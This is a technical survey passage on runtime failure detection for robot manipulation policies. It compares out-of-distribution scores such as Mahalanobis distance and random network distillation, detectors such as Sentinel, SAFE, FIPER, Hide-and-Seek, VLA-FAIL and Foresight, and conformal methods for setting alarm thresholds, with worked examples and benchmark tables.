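Measures of unfamiliarity compare the current input with stored training inputs, and don't use several policies or the robot's movements. Most methods compare *embeddings* rather than the images themselves, because dim light changes nearly every pixel. An embedding is a list of several hundred numbers or more that the policy's network computes from its input as a step toward choosing an action.

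Nearest-neighbour distance is the simplest measure of unfamiliarity. A program stores the embedding of every training input, then scores a new input by the distance from its embedding to the nearest stored one. Using the distance to, say, the tenth nearest instead prevents one odd training input from making similar odd inputs look familiar. The stored list grows with the training data, so some programs group the embeddings into clusters and measure the distance to the nearest cluster centre.

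Plain distance weights all features equally, even though some vary much more than others. Mahalanobis distance corrects for this. The program computes the average embedding μ and the covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each feature varies and which features vary together. The distance of a new embedding *x* from μ is the square root of (*x* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*x* − μ).

With two uncorrelated features, this means dividing each deviation by that feature's standard deviation. Suppose the standard deviations are 1 and 10. A point 5 units from the average along the first feature scores 5/1 = 5, which is very unusual. A point 5 units away along the second scores 5/10 = 0.5, which is ordinary. Plain distance would give both a score of 5.

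The matrix also accounts for correlations between features. Suppose the positions of a mug and the hand holding it each have a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. If both positions are 2 above average, the score is about 2.1. If the mug is 2 above average and the hand is 2 below, the score is about 8.9, because the mug and hand have almost never been so far apart.

Random network distillation (RND) avoids both stored embeddings and matrices. A developer creates a network with fixed random weights, then trains a second network, the predictor, to reproduce its outputs on the training inputs. During use, the gap between the two networks' outputs is the unfamiliarity score. Because the random network's outputs are arbitrary, the predictor can match them only on its training inputs or on inputs similar enough for its training to generalize. If the training generalizes too well,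 the gap stays small on unfamiliar inputs and the score misses them.

Keller and colleagues combine distance with epistemic uncertainty. They treat the training embeddings as measurements of an unknown function and compute how uncertain its value would be at a new embedding. With a single training example and almost no measurement noise, the uncertainty is about 1 − exp(−*d*²/*w*²), where *d* is the distance to the example and *w* is a width the developer chooses. The uncertainty is almost 0 at the example, 0.63 at a distance of *w* and 0.98 at 2*w*. More examples nearby reduce it further, which nearest-neighbour distance wouldn't show. The method needs one policy and no further training. In simulation it performed about as well as a two-policy ensemble and computed the score up to about 50 times faster.

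All these measures depend on the embedding. If the network gives a glass of water and a glass of bleach almost the same numbers, no distance measure can tell them apart. Researchers call this *feature collapse*, and training a policy only to lift glasses does little to prevent it.

### Comparing the scores

Researchers often compare such scores by ROC-AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of failures a detector catches against the share of successes it wrongly flags, at every possible threshold. The ROC-AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen failed rollout scores higher than a randomly chosen successful one, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives 50%, and perfect separation gives 100%.

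Suppose three failed rollouts score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three successful ones score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. The failure scores higher in seven of the nine possible pairs of a failure and a success, so the ROC-AUC is 7/9, or about 78%.

Researchers who study out-of-distribution detection also use ROC-AUC, but they use it to measure how well a detector separates unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones, as Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) do in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*. The same detector could therefore have an ROC-AUC of 95% in a paper that tests whether it can tell new kitchens from old ones, and 50% in a paper that tests whether it can tell which rollouts in the new kitchens fail.

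Lee and Har measured how well several scores separated failures from successes. Their own method makes four copies of a policy, adds small random changes to each copy's weights and measures how much the copies and the original disagree. They ran π0.5 on three sets of simulated tasks after moving the objects, with 500 rollouts per set. The policy succeeded in 43.8%, 21.0% and 32.8% of the rollouts in the three sets, respectively. The figures below are ROC-AUC in per cent.

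| Score | Spatial tasks | Object tasks | Goal tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement among altered copies | 96.1 | 64.0 | 89.1 |
| Spread among one policy's samples | 94.3 | 48.4 | 84.8 |
| Random network distillation | 81.5 | 60.4 | 85.9 |
| Distance to the nearest cluster | 78.2 | 36.9 | 64.8 |

On the spatial tasks, the spread among samples did nearly as well as disagreement, although in theory it mainly measures the harmless kind of uncertainty. A failing policy may well produce scattered movements, so the two kinds of uncertainty are less distinct in practice than in the formulas.

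Every rollout in the table had moved objects, so a detector had to identify which changes would cause a failure, not just that something had changed. On the object tasks, none of the scores identified these changes well, and the distance to the nearest cluster was usually higher for successes than for failures.

### Three hard cases

#### A new tablecloth

A patterned tablecloth changes much of the camera image but not how a robot should set down a cup. A distance measure is likely to raise an alarm, while two policies that have learned to ignore backgrounds should still produce similar actions. Römer and colleagues ran similar tests on real robots, placing new objects such as fruit or a pan in the background. Across all their tests, VFD raised no alarm in 81% of successful rollouts, compared with 58% and 54% for two detectors that looked only for unfamiliar observations.

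If VFD's 81% true negative rate and 72% balanced accuracy are averages over the same tests, it caught about 63% of failures. By the same calculation, the better of the two observation detectors caught about 70% but raised twice as many false alarms. Which detector is preferable depends on how much harm a missed failure could do.

A tablecloth does matter for some policies. In the simulated tests described earlier, Leap-VLA failed far more often when the background changed, so an alarm would often be right for that policy.

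#### A familiar scene with a hidden danger

Sinha and colleagues mention a container whose lid somebody loosened earlier in the task. The container looks the same as before, and demonstrators may always have lifted such containers by the lid. The distance to the training data is therefore small, and any number of models trained on that data will all predict the same action, gripping the lid, which makes the container fall.

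These methods measure epistemic uncertainty about what a demonstrator would do given this input, not about whether the action is safe. As with the folded paint cloth, the robot would need to remember the jar's condition, and neither kind of score provides that memory.

#### Confident and wrong

Models can also agree on a mistake. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model trained only to tell cats from dogs, which may confidently label an aeroplane "cat" if the aeroplane happens to have a feature that separated cats from dogs in training. The paper also reports a test in which a network trained on pictures of aeroplanes, cats and trucks was shown dogs. The network had never needed to tell cats from dogs, so its features for the two overlapped. Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from the familiar classes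 with an ROC-AUC of 53.7%, barely better than guessing.

A robot that reaches to where the sugar used to be makes a similar mistake, and every member of an ensemble could learn that shortcut from the same demonstrations. This might explain the poor results on the object tasks in the table, though Lee and Har didn't test this. One possible clue to this mistake is an unusual combination of image and instruction. Keller and colleagues found that their score could detect unfamiliar combinations of individually familiar inputs.

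### Objections to out-of-distribution detection

#### The wrong question

Li and colleagues argue that the whole approach fails to measure what a developer wants to know, which is whether an input comes from a different source than the training data. Feature-based methods measure whether the network's features are unusual, and uncertainty-based methods measure whether the network's predictions are uncertain among the labels it knows.

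One test of how much a better distance formula could help used an "oracle" trained on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, information a real detector wouldn't have. Even the oracle made errors on the harder sets of images, so no detector using those features could have been perfect. Where the features did contain the difference, it was often in a few dimensions and obscured by the rest. Keeping only the most useful dimensions raised the ROC-AUC of Mahalanobis distance by more than ten percentage points on average, but the best dimensions for one kind of unfamiliar image were wrong for another.

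Uncertainty was an unreliable sign of unfamiliarity because networks were uncertain about familiar photographs that contained several objects, but not about many unfamiliar ones. Li and colleagues set thresholds on common uncertainty scores to accept 95% of familiar images, but these thresholds also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones on average.

They extend the argument to epistemic uncertainty. With unlimited data from one source, a model's parameters would become certain and its epistemic uncertainty would vanish, but unfamiliar inputs would still exist. This is convincing for a simple model whose parameters the data can fully determine. Large networks are more flexible, and Keller and colleagues explain that many functions can fit the same data but may still differ where there is none. The members of an ideal ensemble would therefore keep disagreeing in unfamiliar places even after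 a million demonstrations in one kitchen, though those of a real ensemble may not, because they tend to converge.

The obvious remedies do not solve the problem either. Larger networks with more pretraining detected unfamiliar images better, but improved only slowly on the hardest ones. Training a network to be uncertain about a collection of odd images made it more than 10% worse at handling blurred or otherwise altered versions of familiar ones. A robot trained this way might hesitate whenever it encounters a new tablecloth. Li and colleagues suggest that developers first decide whether they want a model to cope with a change or to flag it.

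The experiments used classifiers, not robots, and a robot's developer may not care whether an input comes from a new source. A score that predicts failures is useful even if it detects new kitchens poorly. But the point about missing features applies fully to robots, because training on demonstrations doesn't push a policy to learn a distinction that never affected the demonstrator's movements.

#### No detector for every case

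A more general objection comes from learning theory. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) proved in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* that a detector trained only on familiar examples cannot be guaranteed to approach the best possible error rate for every possible pairing of familiar and unfamiliar data, even as the examples accumulate. In some cases, this guarantee is impossible even if the pairings are limited to those in which familiar and unfamiliar data never overlap.

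Unfamiliarity is hard to detect because the training data contains only familiar examples. If a robot has trained with white and blue mugs, the data doesn't show whether a turquoise mug is an unseen example of a familiar kind or a new kind. Both possibilities fit the data, so any detector will be wrong in one of the two cases.

Fang and colleagues also found conditions under which detection is learnable, for example when unfamiliar images clearly differ from familiar ones in both content and style. They conclude that developers need different detectors for different circumstances and shouldn't expect one to work in all of them.

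Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, reach more hopeful results by letting the number of examples needed depend on the situation instead of fixing it in advance. Detection then becomes learnable if a gap of at least some known size separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs, but it can remain impossible to learn without one. When the gap exists, their procedure amounts to a nearest-neighbour rule that accepts any input closer to a training example than the size of the gap and flags everything else.

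A robot can detect that an input is unfamiliar only if the input differs measurably from the training data. A glass with no handle may be far from every mug in that data. But a freshly mopped floor may produce the same image as a dry one, leaving no difference for any detector to measure.

#### Unfamiliar to a model trained on the internet

Sinha and colleagues raise a newer problem, which is what "out-of-distribution" means when part of a policy comes from a model pretrained on internet-scale data. The web probably has pictures of almost every household object. Developers who build on somebody else's pretrained model can also rarely inspect its training data, so they can't measure how far a new input is from that data.

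The term is still clear when applied to the robot demonstrations, which are far fewer than the pretraining examples and which the policy's developer usually has. Keller and colleagues measure distance only to these demonstrations. That distance can mislead because pretraining helps policies handle objects that appear in no demonstration.

Sinha and colleagues still call for measures of uncertainty, but ones that match observed accuracy, concern the task at hand and help decide what to do next. VFD partly meets these criteria, because it isn't affected by anything in the image that doesn't change the movements its two policies generate. Keller and colleagues also score the camera images, the instruction and the joint positions separately. If only the instruction is unfamiliar, the robot could ask its owner to rephrase it. If only one camera view is unfamiliar, somebody could check whether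 the camera has moved.

None of these scores measures possible harm, though. Two policies can differ as much on where to put down a sponge as on where to put down a full kettle.

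## Predicting failure during a task

An uncertainty score describes a single moment, but a robot's owner needs enough warning to step in before the whole attempt fails. A *failure detector* is a program that monitors a policy during a rollout, scores how likely the rollout is to fail, and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold.

### How failure differs from novelty

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) sorts rollouts by whether the robot succeeded and whether the researchers had changed the scene. A program that only measures novelty can raise many false alarms, because policies often cope with unfamiliar scenes. One such program, which measured how far the robot's observations were from clusters of familiar ones, flagged 76% of successful rollouts as failures.

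Whether an image shows a failure also depends on what the robot has just done. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Foresight*, give the example of an object resting on a table. This is normal before the robot grasps it, a sign of a missed grasp after the robot has tried to lift it, and correct after the robot has put it down. The three images may be almost identical, so a detector that looks at one image at a time can't distinguish these situations.

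Researchers report a detector's accuracy alongside its detection time, which they usually give as a share of the time limit. Both matter because a detector that raised an alarm at the start of every rollout would catch every failure immediately, and one that waited until the time limit would almost always be right, but neither would be useful.

Rollout length can also make a detector look better than it is. Some simulators end a rollout as soon as the robot succeeds, so failed rollouts last longer. Gu, Ju and colleagues (2025), in *SAFE*, point out that a detector that only measured elapsed time would separate failures from successes perfectly. In tests with these simulators, they compare all rollouts of a task at the length of the shortest one.

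### Plans that disagree, and plans that go nowhere

Suppose a policy plans 16 movements at a time and the robot carries out eight before planning again. The unused half of the old plan covers the same moments as the first half of the new one. If the task is going well, the two should roughly match. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, use this overlap in a detector called Sentinel. Its consistency score, STAC, works as follows:

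1. Each time the policy plans, draw many possible plans from it instead of one.
2. Compare the old set of plans with the new set over the moments they share, using a statistical distance between distributions.
3. Add this distance to a running total.
4. Raise an alarm when the total passes a level that few successful rollouts reached.

The running total can catch a robot that jitters slightly throughout a task as well as one that suddenly reverses.

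A policy can also fail while its plans agree perfectly, for example by standing still or putting an object in the wrong place. For these cases, Sentinel uses a vision-language model, which takes images and text and outputs text, to judge whether the robot is making progress. The model receives a video of the rollout so far and a prompt that describes the task and gives the elapsed time and the time limit.

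GPT-4o took 14 seconds on average to answer, long enough for a policy that produced a new chunk every second to carry out 14 chunks. Agia and colleagues argue that this delay is acceptable because a robot that is merely failing to make progress doesn't need urgent help. This is reasonable for a robot waiting at a closed door, but less convincing for one that smoothly sets down hot tea beside a toddler. That robot's plans agree with each other, so a check for inconsistent plans would miss the mistake, and the toddler could reach the tea before GPT-4o answered.

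Agia and colleagues tested Sentinel on diffusion policies, which turn random numbers into action chunks much as flow-based policies do. Sentinel caught over 97% of failures in simulated and real tasks, and 18% more than either of its two parts alone. The 97% figure does not reflect false alarms.

STAC has done less well in some later tests. Across five tasks, Römer and colleagues measured an average balanced accuracy of 68%, ranging from 88% for pushing a chair to 48% for sorting blocks. They attribute part of the problem to tasks that offer a free choice, like the vase in the corridor. At first, half of the robot's possible plans may go left and half right, but once it has started to the left, they all go left. The later plans then differ greatly from the earlier ones, although nothing is wrong.

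STAC also takes a lot of computation for large policies. Agia and colleagues drew 256 plans at a time, but Gu and colleagues used only ten when they tried it on VLAs. Even with ten, planning took about 1.5 times as long for π0 and 2.2 times as long for π0-FAST. On tasks not used to train the detectors, STAC's ROC-AUC was 85.3% for π0-FAST but 47.9% for π0, slightly worse than guessing.

### Learning what success looks like

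Sentinel needs no examples of failure, which can be dangerous to collect. Other detectors train a network on successful rollouts, so that anything unlike those rollouts gets a high score.

Xu, Nguyen and colleagues compared several such scores in their 2025 project FAIL-Detect. According to Gu and colleagues, the best were random network distillation and logpZO. To compute logpZO, a developer trains a flow-matching model that turns random noise into the embeddings typical of successful rollouts. During use, a program runs the model backwards from the current embedding. A familiar embedding should lead back to ordinary noise, with values near zero, while an unfamiliar one leads to extreme values. The score is the sum of the squares of all these values.

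Both scores measure only unfamiliarity. Römer and colleagues tried to reduce the resulting false alarms with FIPER, which raises an alarm only if the observations are unfamiliar and the policy's actions are uncertain. It measures unfamiliarity with random network distillation. To measure uncertainty, it draws a batch of possible plans, sorts the planned hand positions into bins, and computes the entropy across the bins.

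The vase shows why they chose entropy instead of variance, which can be higher for plans split between two routes than for evenly spread plans. If half of the plans go 30 cm to the left and half 30 cm to the right, the variance is again 900 cm², but with bins 5 cm wide, the entropy is only 1 bit. If the plans were spread evenly over the 60 cm, including the vase, the variance would fall to 300 cm² and the entropy would rise to about 3.6 bits.

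FIPER adds up each score over a short window of recent moments. Römer and colleagues found that using only the current moment's score caused many false alarms. Adding up scores over the whole rollout, as STAC does, often delayed the alarm until the failed rollout had run longer than a successful one would.

FIPER's balanced accuracy averaged 78% with 50 successful rollouts for each simulated task and ten for each real one. The best earlier method, logpZO, reached 69%. FIPER caught 91% of failures, on average 30% of the way to the time limit, but also raised an alarm in 35% of successful rollouts. These figures are probably somewhat optimistic, because Römer and colleagues chose each method's window length and threshold type based on its results on the same tasks.

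If a home robot did 20 tasks a day and failed at one, the error rates in the tests would give its owner about seven false alarms for each real failure caught. The tests deliberately included many altered scenes, so there might be fewer false alarms in a familiar kitchen. But a household that gets several a day may start to ignore all the robot's alarms.

### SAFE and the failure zone

Detectors trained only on successful rollouts have another problem with generalist policies, which people will often ask to do new tasks. If a detector treats everything unlike its training data as a failure, it will flag any new task as a failure. Gu and colleagues therefore trained a detector, SAFE, on both successful and failed rollouts, and tested it on tasks that were not in its training data.

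Gu and colleagues first looked at the numbers, or features, that a VLA computes in its last layer just before it produces a movement. They recorded these features for π0-FAST on ten simulated tasks and used a standard program to map them in two dimensions. Features from failed rollouts gathered in one region, even when the tasks were different. They call this region the "failure zone". In one rollout, the features stayed outside the zone until the robot dropped a pot, and then moved into it.

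The paper's appendix suggests that the failure zone may appear because some policies fail in similar ways on many tasks, rather than because VLAs have a general internal sign of failure. When π0-FAST failed on these tasks, it mostly made unstable movements that carried the arm into odd positions and out of the camera's view. Another VLA, OpenVLA, tended to freeze or shake, and its failures formed scattered clumps instead of a single zone. On a real robot with more varied tasks, the map didn't clearly separate failures from successes.

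SAFE is a small neural network that takes these features and outputs a failure score. One version, SAFE-MLP, has two layers. It gives each moment of a rollout a value between 0 and 1 and keeps a running total. Training raises the values in failed rollouts and lowers them in successful ones. Another version, SAFE-LSTM, uses a network with a memory of earlier moments. Either version typically takes less than a minute to train, and adds less than a millisecond to each of the policy's computations.

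The main tests used four combinations of policy and simulator. In the three that used the LIBERO simulator, Gu and colleagues held back three of the ten tasks and trained the detector on rollouts of the other seven. They also ran π0-FAST on a real arm, with 13 tasks such as closing a drawer and unfolding a cloth. They collected 30 successes and 30 failures for each task and held back three tasks. Each distance score in the table is the distance to past successes minus the distance to past failures, so the distance measures also used failed rollouts. Figures are ROC-AUC in per cent, and "seen" means new rollouts of tasks used in training.

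| Score | Simulation, seen | Simulation, unseen | Real arm, seen | Real arm, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE-MLP | 81.4 | 78.0 | 86.8 | 64.2 |
| SAFE-LSTM | 82.3 | 77.0 | 77.3 | 58.7 |
| Distance to nearest neighbours (cosine) | 81.3 | 73.9 | 80.2 | 59.5 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 80.3 | 67.5 | 75.5 | 53.9 |
| logpZO | 79.7 | 71.0 | 64.4 | 52.2 |
| Random network distillation | 74.6 | 66.0 | 62.0 | 45.8 |
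| Least likely action token | 55.8 | 61.6 | 53.7 | 48.6 |

The bottom row uses the action probabilities that some VLAs output. Three similar scores averaged between 48% and 58% in simulation, so these probabilities were of little use here. (Only two of the four simulated combinations provide them.)

On seen tasks in simulation, Mahalanobis distance did nearly as well as SAFE-MLP. On unseen tasks, it lost about 13 points, while SAFE-MLP lost three. A detector also has a training distribution, and a task outside it can make the detector unreliable just when the policy needs monitoring. But the averages exaggerate the difference between the two methods. Most of the drop for Mahalanobis distance came from one simulator, where it fell from 88.4% to 52.8% and the results varied enormously depending on which tasks were held out. Over the other three combinations, it lost only about five points.

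On the real arm, every method did much worse on unseen tasks. SAFE-MLP's score fell by more than 22 points to 64.2%, which means that in more than a third of the pairs of failed and successful rollouts, it rated the successful one as more likely to fail. The unseen tasks used the same arm as the training tasks, so predicting failure in a stranger's kitchen might be harder.

A detector's weaker performance on new tasks matters more because the policy also fails more often on them. Gu and colleagues put typical VLA success rates at 80% to 90% on familiar tasks and 30% to 60% on new ones. Suppose a policy fails at 10% of familiar tasks and 50% of new ones. If its detector catches 90% of failures on familiar tasks and 60% on new ones, undetected failures would rise from 1% of rollouts to 20%.

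SAFE's alarms often came early. Gu and colleagues had people watch videos of failed rollouts and mark when they would have taken over. In one simulated test with π0-FAST, SAFE-MLP predicted 40% of the failures after only the first moment of the rollout. An alarm that early can't be a response to a mistake, so the detector was probably responding to something about the task or the starting layout. Such an alarm could still be useful by letting a robot decline a task before picking anything up.

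### Finding the moment a rollout goes wrong

SAFE's training labels are crude because each one covers a whole rollout. If a robot picks up a carrot correctly and then misses the bowl, the good grasp is labeled "failed" too. Marking the moment of failure in every video by hand would be slow, and some failures have no clear moment, such as when a robot keeps missing a grasp until its time runs out.

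Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, get more out of the same labels by changing what the training rewards. Their detector, Hide-and-Seek, also takes a VLA's internal features. Its training has two parts:

- **Between rollouts:** the highest score in a failed rollout should exceed the highest score in a successful one by a set margin. If the margin is 1 and the two peaks are 0.6 and 0.3, the penalty is 1 − 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.7. The rest of the failed rollout can keep low scores.
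- **Within a failed rollout:** the program finds the sharpest rise in the score and treats it as the start of the failure. The average score after that point should exceed the average before it.

The comparison between rollouts contributes most to the accuracy. With OpenVLA, balanced accuracy was 82.5% using only the comparison between rollouts, 57.9% using only the comparison within rollouts, and 84.3% using both. The sharpest rise in the scores is not very informative until they have begun to separate failures from successes.

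Park and colleagues compared Hide-and-Seek with SAFE-MLP on the same rollouts. The table gives balanced accuracy in per cent.

| Test | SAFE-MLP, seen | SAFE-MLP, unseen | Hide-and-Seek, seen | Hide-and-Seek, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-10 simulator, OpenVLA | 82.3 | 77.5 | 85.2 | 83.4 |
| LIBERO-10 simulator, π0 | 87.0 | 80.1 | 88.5 | 89.2 |
| VLABench simulator, π0.5 | 78.8 | 64.1 | 85.6 | 71.3 |
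| Real arm, cube tasks | 99.2 | 79.7 | 96.6 | 91.4 |
| Real arm, kitchen tasks | 78.4 | 87.8 | 96.8 | 97.2 |

Hide-and-Seek did better on unseen tasks in all five tests, so better use of the labels seems to help a detector generalise. On VLABench, its score was still 14 points lower on unseen tasks than on seen ones. Some scores were higher on unseen tasks, which suggests the choice of held-back tasks affects the results a good deal.

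Park and colleagues also tried a vision-language model with 8 billion parameters as a monitor, much like the progress check in Sentinel. Its balanced accuracy was 71.2%, and it took 2.3 seconds per step, compared with about a millisecond for Hide-and-Seek. The comparison may be a little unfair to the larger model, because a whole rollout was classified as a failure if the model judged that even one frame showed failure.

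### Cheaper checks without failure data

Unlike SAFE and Hide-and-Seek, *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) doesn't need recordings of failures. It instead combines two familiar signals, using versions of each that require less computation.

One part of VLA-FAIL measures the Mahalanobis distance between the policy's last-layer features and those of its training data. A flow-based policy starts from random numbers, which would make its features vary even when the camera image doesn't, so VLA-FAIL uses the same numbers for every measurement. It computes a distance for each future step in the plan and keeps the largest.

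The other part checks whether successive plans agree, as STAC does, but it compares only the plan the robot is following and the new one. It divides the average gap between them by the distance the new plan covers, because a small disagreement matters more in precise work. In one direction of movement, a gap of 1 cm scores 0.5 if the hand is about to move 2 cm, but 0.05 if it is about to move 20 cm. The program then smooths the score so that each new value counts for a tenth, which makes a single change of plan unlikely to trigger an alarm.

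VLA-FAIL raises an alarm if either of its parts passes its threshold, whereas FIPER requires both of its scores to pass theirs. When Römer and colleagues changed FIPER to accept either score, it caught at least 93% of failures but flagged at least 57% of successful rollouts. VLA-FAIL uses different scores, so its rates may be quite different, but any rule that accepts either part will raise the false alarms of both.

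Seligmann and colleagues ran two VLAs on six real tasks, with roughly 80 rollouts for each policy and task. The consistency check worked well when a failing robot moved jerkily. The feature distance tended to do better when the robot repeated a movement endlessly or defaulted to an action that didn't fit the scene. Combining the two ranked among the top three methods on nearly all the tasks and added only 1% to 2% to the policy's planning time.

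Combining the consistency check with the feature distance didn't always help. For π0.5 on a kitchen task, the consistency check scored 0.99 alone but 0.74 with the feature distance added. The score is the area under a curve of precision (the share of alarms that are right) against recall (the share of failures caught), where 1 is perfect. A developer who knows how a particular policy fails might do better with one signal.

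VLA-FAIL can miss failures in which a robot confidently stops, or ignores its instruction and smoothly does something else. The second case is a concern because some of the policies tested earlier largely ignored their instructions. Seligmann and colleagues suggest adding a vision-language model to catch such failures, and warn that developers can't rely on VLA-FAIL alone for safety around people.

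### Predicting what the plan will do

Many household tasks last much longer than those in most of these tests. Zhang and colleagues built Foresight, a detector for long tasks. It uses a *world model*, a network that predicts how a scene will change if the robot takes given actions. They took the image-processing part of an existing world model, V-JEPA 2, and trained a new predictor on robot rollouts.

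Whenever the policy produces a plan, the world model uses the plan and the current image to predict an embedding of the result. A second network uses the whole sequence of these predictions to produce a failure score. This network learns from labels that give only the final outcome of each rollout. Foresight needs the camera images and planned actions but not the policy's internal features, so developers could use it with a policy whose internals they can't access.

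Rollouts in the longest test, a set of simulated household tasks called BEHAVIOR-1K, averaged 8,557 steps, about 34 times as many as in LIBERO. Foresight's balanced accuracy there was 78%, compared with 64% for the next best method. The difference in ROC-AUC was much smaller, 76% against 72%. ROC-AUC doesn't depend on the threshold, so much of the 14-point gain may come from a threshold that suited the scores better rather than from scores that separated failures from successes better. Zhang and colleagues also reported accuracy at the threshold setting that worked best for each method, which a developer couldn't know in advance.

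On two real arms, Foresight had the highest ROC-AUC in three of four combinations of robot and policy, with scores of 87% to 93%. A version that judged each moment separately scored 50% to 59%, little better than chance. This supports the point about the object on the table, that a detector needs the history of the rollout.

### Practical differences

All seven detectors set their thresholds by conformal prediction, which uses scores from past successful rollouts to limit false alarms. They differ in what they require.

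| Detector | Data needed | Computing cost | When alarms come | Tests on real robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentinel | Successful rollouts and a task description | Many plans per step; 14 seconds per GPT-4o answer | Consistency check alone: 42% of the time limit* | Pushing a chair |
| FAIL-Detect (logpZO) | Successful rollouts | One extra network | 35% of the time limit* | Folding a rope, pushing a chair* |
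| FIPER | 10 to 50 successful rollouts per task | One extra network and a batch of plans per step | 30% of the time limit* | Folding a rope, pushing a chair |
| SAFE | Successful and failed rollouts | Under 1 millisecond per step | Sometimes before a person would take over | 13 tasks on one arm |
| VLA-FAIL | The policy's training data and calibration rollouts | 1% to 2% more planning time | 8% to 49% of the rollout, counting a miss as 100% | Six tasks |
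| Hide-and-Seek | Successful and failed rollouts | About 1 millisecond per step | Near the start of the failure | Two groups of tasks on one arm |
| Foresight | Successful and failed rollouts | A world model running beside the policy | Score available before each new chunk | Four tasks on two arms |

\* In the tests by Römer and colleagues.

Only the starred times come from the same rollouts, so the other times don't show which detector is fastest. For a VLA with a fixed set of tasks and plenty of recorded failures, SAFE or Hide-and-Seek looks like a sensible choice. A developer without recorded failures could start with VLA-FAIL, which takes little compute to run.

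### Task failure and harm

These detectors mostly learn to predict whether a robot will complete its task, not whether it will hurt someone or break something. SAFE, Hide-and-Seek and Foresight label a rollout 1 if the robot fails and 0 if it succeeds. If the tea robot sets its cup down at the edge of a table beside a toddler, the label is 0, so training lowers the failure score for that behaviour. Detectors that learn only from successes have the same problem, because that rollout would count as normal operation.

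Very different failures also get the same label. Gu and colleagues describe some failed rollouts in which the robot seemed to be doing well but ran out of time, and these count the same as a rollout in which it breaks something. A detector could catch 95% of failures and still miss most of the dangerous ones if those were rare and looked different from the rest.

Jerky movements, dropped objects and slipping grasps can injure someone as well as ruin a task, and several of these detectors respond to them. Developers could also train the same small networks on labels for spills, breakages or hard contact with a person, but they would need recordings of such events. These events are much rarer than missed grasps, and recording them is far more dangerous.

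## Setting the alarm, and what the guarantees cover

A failure detector outputs a score, and its developer must choose the threshold at which that score triggers an alarm. A lower threshold catches more failures but interrupts more tasks that would have succeeded. The seven detectors compared earlier all use conformal prediction, which sets the threshold from a chosen limit on false alarms, such as 10%. This method doesn't require knowing how the policy or the detector works, but its guarantee covers less than it first appears to.

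### A threshold from ranks

Suppose the tea robot has completed 99 successful rollouts in a test kitchen. The developer records the highest score in each one, because an alarm sounds if the score passes the threshold even once. Then the robot completes another successful rollout. If nothing about the robot or the kitchen has changed, the highest score in the new rollout has a 1% chance of taking each rank among the 100, from lowest to highest.

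The developer sets the threshold at the 90th smallest of the 99 old peaks. The new peak exceeds the threshold only if it ranks 91st or higher among all 100. Ten of the 100 ranks qualify, so the chance of a false alarm is 10%.

For *n* rollouts and a limit α, the threshold is the *k*th smallest peak, where *k* is (*n* + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. The argument requires exchangeability, which means that reordering the old and new rollouts doesn't change the joint probability of their scores. It doesn't require the scores to follow a bell curve, or even to predict failure well.

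The number of successful rollouts determines how low a false-alarm limit the developer can usefully set. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) uses 19 successful rollouts per task and a 5% limit. Since 20 × 0.95 = 19, the threshold is the largest of the 19 peaks. With 18 rollouts, the threshold would have to be the 19th smallest of 18 peaks, which doesn't exist, so the developer could guarantee the 5% limit only by never raising an alarm. A 1% limit requires at least 99 successful rollouts.

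Some developers leave out the "+ 1". *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) does this and treats its error level as approximate. With ten rollouts and a 10% limit, the ordinary 90th percentile is the ninth-smallest peak, and a new successful rollout has a 2/11 (18%) chance of exceeding it. With hundreds of rollouts, leaving out the "+ 1" makes a negligible difference.

A more serious mistake is to set the threshold from the scores of single steps instead of the peak score of each rollout. Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, trained a detector to recognise the last steps before a failure. Within failed rollouts, it separated those steps from earlier ones with an ROC-AUC of 97.2%. They set its threshold at the 95th percentile of step scores from rollouts with unaltered images. On those same rollouts, it raised an average of 3.32 warnings per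 rollout. Some warnings may have been right, since the policy often failed even with unaltered images. But a 5% alarm rate per step can produce a much higher rate per rollout. If every rollout had 100 steps, each with an independent 5% chance of an alarm, 99.4% of rollouts would have at least one.

### A threshold that changes during the task

A constant threshold works poorly for some scores. SAFE-MLP, for example, keeps a running total, so its score rises even when the task is going well. Suppose successful rollouts typically reach a total of 2 after ten steps and 20 after 100. A constant threshold has to be higher than the final totals, so it might be 25. A rollout that reaches 12 after ten steps is clearly unusual, but it won't trigger an alarm until much later.

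Functional conformal prediction lets the threshold follow the usual course of the score. Park and colleagues use it in roughly this way:

1. Split the successful rollouts into two groups, with 30% in one and 70% in the other.
2. Use the smaller group to compute the average score at each step.
3. For each rollout in the larger group, find the most that its score ever rises above that average.
4. Apply the rank rule to these amounts to get a margin.
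5. During use, raise an alarm when the score exceeds the average for that step plus the margin.

With 99 rollouts in the larger group and a 10% limit, the margin is the 90th smallest amount. If the margin is 5, the threshold is 7 after ten steps and 25 after 100, so the rollout that reached 12 triggers an alarm early. Park and colleagues also rescale the amounts, so their margin can differ between steps.

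Each rollout still contributes only one number, so the limit applies to the whole rollout, not to each step. The average has to come from separate rollouts, because a rollout used to compute the average would tend to lie closer to it than a new one would.

### What the limit covers

Agia's guarantee is that, if there is no distribution shift, the probability of an alarm at any point during a new successful rollout is at most the chosen limit.

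The guarantee covers only successful rollouts. No failures went into the calculation, so it doesn't limit how many failures the detector misses. A program that drew one random number at the start of each rollout and used it as the score would meet a 10% limit on false alarms but catch only 10% of failures.

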